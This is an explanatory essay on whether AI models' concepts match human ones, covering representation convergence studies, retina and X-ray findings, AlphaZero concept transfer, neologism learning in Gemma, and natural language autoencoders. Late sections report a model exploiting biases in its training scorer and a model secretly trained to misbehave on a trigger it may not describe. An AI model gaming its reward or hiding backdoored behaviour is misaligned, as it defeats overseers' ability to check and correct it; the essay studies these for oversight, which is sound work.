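In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue from experiments that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The researchers treat pictures and sentences as shadows of the same world, and they expect a network that learns enough from either to recover a model of that world.

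"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than a network that does one. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation if there is one. And networks tend toward simple solutions, which makes large ones less likely to develop needlessly elaborate schemes of their own.

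Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped, with a score of 1 meaning that they always matched. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, even though the language models had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another.

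The highest score between vision and language models was only 0.16. If the measure uses ten neighbours, fewer than two of them match on average. That is still well above chance, which would be about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand pictures. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also accept that models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives. For example, a caption cannot fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech.

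### Does the convergence survive closer tests?

Later studies question how much the models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons large models can look more alike than they are. First, on many measures, unrelated models get higher scores when their activations contain more numbers. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives two 12-layer models 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models 2,304.

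To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the scores many times. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs typically produced. On global measures, which compare the whole pattern of similarities, most of the apparent convergence disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were near one another, but not in the distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours.

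The correction may have removed too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the global trend can vanish because of how the correction handles the best match over many layers. For Meta's LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

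*Back into Plato's Cave* found that models' nearest neighbours overlap far less when researchers use many more pictures, and took this as a sign that models share only coarse structure. At least part of the drop has a simpler cause, which is that adding pictures makes the test stricter. Among a thousand pictures, a husky's ten nearest neighbours might be assorted dogs. Among a million, they might all be huskies in similar poses, so the models would have to agree on much finer distinctions to pick the same ones.

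*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share relations between items, at both large and small scales, rather than exact distances. Part of its evidence comes from the shortest network of links that joins all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence adds little to what the neighbour tests had already shown.

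Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can judge whether models converge without specifying which differences to ignore. A measure that ignores too many may be unable to tell any two models apart, while models of different designs will generally fail a measure that requires identical distances.

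Similarity can also come from design rather than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The study used a kind of global measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, they show that a high score does not establish that two models have learned the same thing about the world. The study also found that trained models that represented their inputs similarly still reasoned differently.

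### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Even complete convergence between models would not show that they converge on human concepts. Language models describe the same world, but they also learn from text that people wrote and mostly use the same basic design. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think and perform like people, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. These influences could keep models' concepts close to ours while they learn mostly from us, but may not do so for a model that goes on to learn from proteins or from its own experiments. Olah's conjecture is compatible with complete convergence, since all sufficiently capable models might learn the same alien concepts.

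Some direct evidence shows agreement between models' concepts and people's. Researchers worked out distances between colours from how colour words occur together in text, and these distances closely matched how people perceive those colours. Some vision models also rate the similarity of pictures much as people do, although they weren't trained to imitate human judgments. But these results concern things people already perceive and talk about, so they don't show whether a model that surpasses people at a task will do so with familiar concepts.

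*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a broader test. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, the factors that make models converge (larger size, training on more tasks, and learning from both pictures and text) should also make them match brain activity better. A positive result would extend the hypothesis to people, but it would not show that they could put the shared structure into words, just as people can recognise a face without being able to say how.

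*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structure does not guarantee similar meaning. Suppose one model has a state that responds to dogs, and another has a state that responds to dogs and to foxes at dusk. The two states would behave identically on a set of daytime photographs. An overseer who labelled both "dog" would be wrong about the second, and would find out only when that model was shown a fox at dusk.

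Huh and colleagues limit their argument for convergence to systems that do many tasks well. They say a specialised system, such as one that predicts protein structures, might take shortcuts of its own. So even if they are right about general-purpose models, a specialised model may still have concepts that neither people nor other models share.

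## What machine knowledge have people failed to name, and could they still learn it?

Neural networks have sometimes made predictions or choices that experts could neither match nor explain. The best-documented cases come from medicine, chess and image recognition. Eye doctors can now name several differences between men's and women's retinas that they had not known they could use. Grandmasters seem to have learned some of the chess program AlphaZero's ideas from examples, although nobody has defined those ideas well. The researchers who showed that networks can detect a patient's race from an X-ray could not name the cues the networks used, and did not try to teach people to recognize them from examples.

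### Men's and women's retinas

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They did not expect the photographs to reveal a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age and other risk factors for heart disease. When they tested the networks on two further groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients, the predictions of sex had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 in both. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

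The team made heat maps showing which parts of each photograph most influenced a prediction. Ophthalmologists examined maps for 100 photographs without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map only gives a location, so a doctor still has to work out what about the disc matters. The team also made the maps with smaller, less powerful networks, so the most accurate networks may have relied on something else.

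Later results were less impressive. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in a 2020 letter on *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reached 0.93, but its network classified only 78.6 per cent of photographs from another source correctly. Its results pointed to the fovea, the small pit that gives us sharp central vision, and not to the optic disc. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reached 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of eye patients. The signal is evidently real, but its strength depends on who is photographed and how.

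One way to look for the cues is to start with features eye doctors already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that predicted young adults' sex from the paths of the blood vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc, and the colour of the area around it. The model's AUC was about 0.78. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, and their optic discs were more oval. The AUC is well below 0.97, but the two figures come from different populations, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the measurements miss.

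In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues started from a network instead. They used explanations of its behaviour to form hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ, then tested these on new photographs. According to a conference abstract of the study, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, they confirmed five of their nine hypotheses. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more junctions and branches, the vessels covered a larger area in the upper outer quarter, and the region around the optic disc was darker.

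The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards they did much better, improving by 2.63 times the typical spread in scores (the effect size). The effect size alone doesn't show how accurate they became. If the spread was 5 percentage points, a rise from 50 to about 63 per cent would produce this effect.

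So people could learn to do something that experienced specialists had been unable to do, using words already in the language, such as "longer" and "darker". This is good evidence that people may be able to describe a cue even if no one has yet done so. It is weaker evidence about the network, which may not use every real difference between men's and women's eyes. Researchers could check this as Biederman and Shiffrar did with chick sexers, by seeing whether the trained doctors and the network misjudge the same photographs. There may also be more cues to find. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that diabetic eye disease may add sex differences that healthy eyes do not have.

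### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Much of what it learned is nevertheless familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. The unfamiliar part may lie deeper in such networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift towards "alien representations", though a layer can also lose a human concept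 because the concept is no longer useful for choosing a move.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented each concept as a vector, v, a direction in the network's activation space. Their procedure had four steps.

1. Collect positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These positions are likely to involve something that the program learned late in training.
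2. For each position, record the line of play that AlphaZero chose and some lines that it considered and rejected. Look for a v that gives the positions along the chosen line higher scores than those along the rejected lines.
3. Keep only the concepts that another player can learn from examples.
4. Keep only the concepts that AlphaZero's own games express better than human games do.

The score in step 2 is v · z, where z is the activation for a position. To calculate it, multiply each number in v by the matching number in z and add up the results. The researchers solve

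minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. There must be some gap between the two sides, or v could be all zeros. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, the chosen line might give (3, 1, 2) and the rejected line (1, 1, 4). With v = (1, 0, 0), the scores are 3 and 1, so v satisfies the constraint with a single non-zero number. In one of the layers the researchers used, an activation has 16,384 numbers. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

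For step 3, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time on positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers trained it to copy the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Examples of the concept helped more, and the student learned quickly from them. To reach the same level by playing against itself, it would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

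Step 4 compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers fed positions from both into the network and extracted the main patterns in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector, v, from each set of patterns, and counted the concept as new only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

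"New" here means rare in the games people have played. The filter would count an idea as new even if grandmasters knew it well but avoided it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept found this way may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each set covered three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

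| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but present the study only as a proof of concept. If scores on each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

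The lack of a control group is a larger problem, since all four grandmasters studied the solutions for their concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, but think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. Their own experiment with the student network gives some reason for doubt, because examples of a concept also made the network better at unrelated positions. A fair test would give some grandmasters the same amount of time with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

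One puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if that pawn had not moved.

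The plan in a single puzzle is easy to explain to anyone who knows chess, but it is much harder to say what that puzzle shares with the others that the same vector picks out. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That could describe a lot of good chess, and they concede that their explanation may not capture the concept fully. Yet the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

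Perhaps the examples share something that the description misses, and the grandmaster learned to sense it. Or the vector may group together plans that have little in common, and the grandmaster may have benefited from seeing AlphaZero's style. Two extra puzzles are too little evidence to decide between these explanations. A better test would give one group of players the written description and another the examples. If only the group given the examples improved, that would be much better evidence that people can learn a machine's concept without having words for it.

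### Race in X-rays

Radiologists widely assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary neural networks can predict race from medical images. The researchers used self-reported race and treated it as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays, the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, and they did nearly as well on images from hospitals outside their training data. Networks could also predict race from mammograms (0.81), X-rays of the neck (0.92) and CT scans of the chest (up to 0.96).

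The researchers tested the obvious explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from a suspected factor alone, and a low score means the factor is not enough. They also removed a factor from the images to see whether the network could still predict race without it, which a high score would show.

| Possible explanation | What the model had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
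| Breast tissue | Breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| A combination | Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas cut to a uniform level | 0.94–0.96 |
| Visible disease | X-rays with no abnormal findings | 0.91–0.95 |

The networks also did well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, which makes differences in equipment a less likely explanation. But a network trained on a set of patients in which diseases were equally distributed had an AUC of only 0.75. Some of that drop may have occurred because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, but differences in disease could also have contributed more to the networks' performance than the other tests suggest. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that several factors together might explain part of the networks'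 success.

The researchers then tried to find where in the image the information about race was. They divided chest X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single square was enough for nearly the same accuracy as the whole image. The networks beat chance even on images shrunk to four pixels by four. They also predicted race well when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, leaving pictures that radiologists could not recognize as X-rays.

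These results suggest that many cues overlap and that any one of them may be enough. If so, an expert probably could not circle the right spot, as Heimer Carlson did for chicks, because there is no single spot. A description might have to list many faint tendencies, and an observer who removed one to test its importance would see almost no change.

People might still be able to learn the cues that a model uses to identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues report the belief that radiologists cannot do this, but their main results do not test it. Nor did they show radiologists thousands of labelled images with feedback, which is how chick sexers learn. The ophthalmologists in the retina study also started at chance. The X-ray investigators could not put the model's knowledge into words, but their study leaves open whether people could learn it from examples.

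### Patterns too faint to see

Someone who can experiment with an image classifier can often make it mistake a dog for a cat by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the classifier is responding to real patterns in photographs, although many researchers had regarded these adversarial examples as errors in the network. They called the patterns non-robust features, because they help predict the right label but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

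In their main experiment, the researchers took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a classifier labelled it "cat", and added it to a new training set with that label. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures recognised cats in ordinary photographs. It could not have learned this from the visible dogs, so the faint alterations must have carried information about real cats. The researchers also made a training set that kept only the robust features, and networks trained on it in the usual way were harder to fool.

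A pattern can be too faint for human eyes and still have a simple description, such as a slight difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. So when Ilyas and colleagues call the non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", the "thus" does not follow. Their experiments used networks and did not test whether people could learn the patterns if someone amplified them.

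Some of the patterns may also be parts of things people already recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but telling details, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If this is right, an overseer would already have the concept but would not know how much weight the network gives to that detail. Other non-robust features might respond to regularities in the dataset that are unrelated to anything we would call a cat.

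Other researchers have questioned how much knowledge the patterns contain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no predictive features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Those examples are bugs, and the blind spots contain no knowledge about cats that anyone could translate.

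For the patterns that do predict something, the obstacle may be human eyesight, not language. A written rule might be to compare the average brightness of two sets of a thousand pixels and answer "cat" if they differ by more than 0.1%. A person could apply this rule with a computer, but it would not help them judge the picture by eye, just as Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle does not help someone ride one.

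## Can new words or automatic translation close the gap?

If a model relies on a concept that English has no word for, people could invent a word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that people should do this. The researchers assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they expect the difference to grow as machines overtake people at more tasks. New words (neologisms) would let people and machines refer to each other's concepts.

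They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. But people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and could not form words like "houseboat". A neologism therefore replaces a description that is too long to keep repeating. If nobody could explain a concept, even at length, naming it would not help people understand it.

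In their view, a useful word is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would almost never apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. They see the same two errors in AI research. Tracing every computation in a network is too detailed, and recording only its inputs and outputs is too general.

A new label can also stop people from assuming they already understand a concept. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would add a small M to "sentiment", for "machine", as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

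A word conveys little to someone who lacks the background. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) gave the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which she described as a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She said her listeners would need to learn a lot about Korean culture to truly understand it. Someone who knows only the word learns almost nothing from "she feels jeong for her old landlord". Kim's description helps, but a person who has heard it may still be unsure whether two colleagues who bicker every day feel jeong for each other.

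Nobody starts out with the background for a machine's concept, so somebody must still teach it, through a description or examples like those the grandmasters studied. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they recommend coining words for concepts just beyond what the learner already grasps.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues tested their idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. The researchers added a new token with its own embedding and used it in prompts. They paired each prompt with one response that fitted the intended meaning and one that did not. They then trained only the new embedding, so that the model favoured the fitting response. Because no other weights changed, the model behaves exactly as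 before on text without the new word.

One new word was an instruction for Gemma to keep to a requested length. The ordinary model never did this on the test questions, whether the researchers asked for 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with the new word, many more of Gemma's answers were the right length.

The researchers used another new word to ask Gemma for varied answers. They had it repeatedly guess at a chosen number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time. Without the word, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even after 100 guesses its average chance of success was only about 20 per cent. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

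People use both words to tell a machine what they want, but an overseer usually needs to learn what the machine means. In a smaller experiment with that aim, Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused on safety grounds. Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma rated the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2. The experiment reveals something about which answers Gemma prefers, but people have to read the answers to learn it.

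### Asking the model for a definition

A model might itself also explain the new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma. They asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve questions about the word's meaning. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a definition.

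To check a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far Gemma's behaviour moved towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (x − base) / (target − base)

Here base is Gemma's ordinary behaviour, target is the behaviour in the training examples, and x is Gemma's behaviour when the prompt includes the word or definition. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a definition that brought the average down to 22 would close half the gap.

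| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long definitions worked nearly as well as the words. The clear failure was the word that made Gemma overuse "like". This concept is easy to state, but Gemma's synonyms for the word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had started the word's embedding from the one for "single", so Gemma may have been describing that starting point rather than what training added. They suspect the long definition failed because Gemma's replies to the questions showed the habit more than they described it.

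Some synonyms, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, worked although their plain meaning had little to do with their effect. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65 per cent of the gap. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. A person who found "lack" in a text belief store would probably misread it, even though both models responded to it with shorter answers.

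A definition can outperform the new word and still mislead a reader. The definition of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, or to reply with random characters. It made Gemma's answers worse than the training examples, but a reader would not learn from it that the word meant "incorrect". The check measures only a definition's effect on the model, so it does not test whether a person would understand the word.

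All seven concepts also had short English descriptions, which the researchers had used to generate the training examples, so Gemma was recovering concepts that people could already express. A harder case was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This concept is easy to define, but a person would probably struggle to identify such answers. With the new word in the prompt, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a new word can give people control over a concept even if they would struggle to apply it themselves.

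### Labelling features and questioning activations

Translation tools describe a model's activations in existing words. The Jacobian lens does this with single tokens. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a large set. Many features match a recognisable topic or grammatical pattern. To label a feature, a language model reads the passages where it is most active and describes what they have in common. Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text.

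A high score does not show that the label is right. The OpenAI team that first automated the procedure in 2023 warned that the test cannot distinguish what a direction responds to from something that tends to occur with it, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat the warning in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A label can therefore fail on new text, much as the snow rule for huskies failed on grass.

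LatentQA, an alternative to labelling features, trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training requires activations for which researchers already know some answers. For example, they can instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record an activation from later in the conversation, and train the second model to say what the first was going to talk about. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added other training tasks, such as predicting the text around an activation, and found that each addition improved the results. In one example, a model had learned to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it, and their trained model identified both the aim and the word from the first model's activations.

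An oracle can give correct answers without revealing anything about the model's thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Oracles can also be confidently wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 per cent. When they asked one about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names.

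### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders, the main subject of that Anthropic paper, do not need questions with known answers. They consist of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

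FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many activations. If the rebuilt activations have an average squared error of 3, and always guessing h̄ gives 10, the FVE is 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training for accurate rebuilding raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models.

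The rebuilt activations were missing 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, but this figure does not measure how much English cannot express. Descriptions were shorter than 500 tokens, so some of the missing information may not have fitted. The verbalizer may not have learned to describe some of it, and the reconstructor may have failed to use some of the information in the descriptions. The score also kept rising by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training steps.

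The missing share would be misleadingly small if the two copies had developed a private code that looked like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Edits to the descriptions can also be used to change what the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the rest of the description. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

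In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They looked and found such examples.

Descriptions can also express ideas that labels for single features miss. The researchers had an AI investigator examine a model that exploited known biases in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, that system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Labelled features led the investigator to particular habits, such as adding chocolate, while full descriptions sometimes identified the general strategy of exploiting the biases. However, the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions was a copy of the model under investigation and had inherited its knowledge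 of the biases, so it may have supplied part of the explanation from that knowledge.

### Fluent descriptions that are false

Many statements in the descriptions are wrong. Researchers can check those about the text the model was reading. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 were right about the theme of the text 64 per cent of the time, about particular people or things 28 per cent of the time, and about details 24 per cent of the time. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

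The same post describes two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test whether accurate rebuilding requires true descriptions. One began with Claude's sincere guesses, and the other with guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the second autoencoder's claims about the text were false. Even the first autoencoder's share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent as it learned to rebuild activations.

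This is possible partly because a few correct words account for most of the score. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that began with only the paragraph about the final token still reached an FVE of 0.67. A high score may therefore show little more than that the description identifies the word the model has just read. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual data, and its normal autoencoder produced much less accurate descriptions than Anthropic's. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that the starting data affected how plausible the final descriptions were.

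Šekrst and Geld explain that the rebuilding score cannot settle the matter because a description has to identify a state but need not be right about what the state does. Suppose a description lists words that a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the score will hardly change if that claim is replaced with the claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class.

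To check that part, researchers have to change the state and see how the model responds, as they did with the rabbit. Šekrst and Geld argue that even a successful change shows only that the state affects the behaviour, not whether it is a belief, an instruction or just a tendency to produce certain words. Researchers also can't easily run such checks on every description.

### Better training and its limits

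One remedy is to reward true statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check claims against the text and rewarded accuracy during the last 50 rounds of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. This works only for claims that somebody can check, so it does not directly protect against false claims about the model's own reasoning.

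Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone. Qwen's activations apparently contained clues that it could not use in its answers, even though answers such as "Victorian" or "a native speaker of Japanese" are easy to put into words.

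More training did not always help. As the autoencoders got better at rebuilding activations, their descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen solved maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information contributes little to the rebuilding score, so other details replace it. Improving the score can therefore remove information an overseer wants.

The computation required is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers can save some effort by reusing an autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model still worked almost as well after that model received light further training.

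Some information may be inaccessible to all these methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model secretly trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers do not know how common such cases are, though they say the problem has not hindered their audits so far.

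### Sentences made of vectors

A middle course keeps the structure of sentences but gives up ordinary words. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposed that machines write in a medium of their own, which he called quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). These replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers that the machine learns, and grammar with a graph, a set of points joined by links.

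Drexler's longer report, *QNRs*, argues that natural language is a poor fit for neural networks. Networks learn through small adjustments, and a vector can change by any amount, but there is no word one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A vector can also hold more information. A vector of 1,000 numbers with 8 bits each could in principle convey 8,000 bits, about 500 times the roughly 16 bits of a word picked from 50,000.

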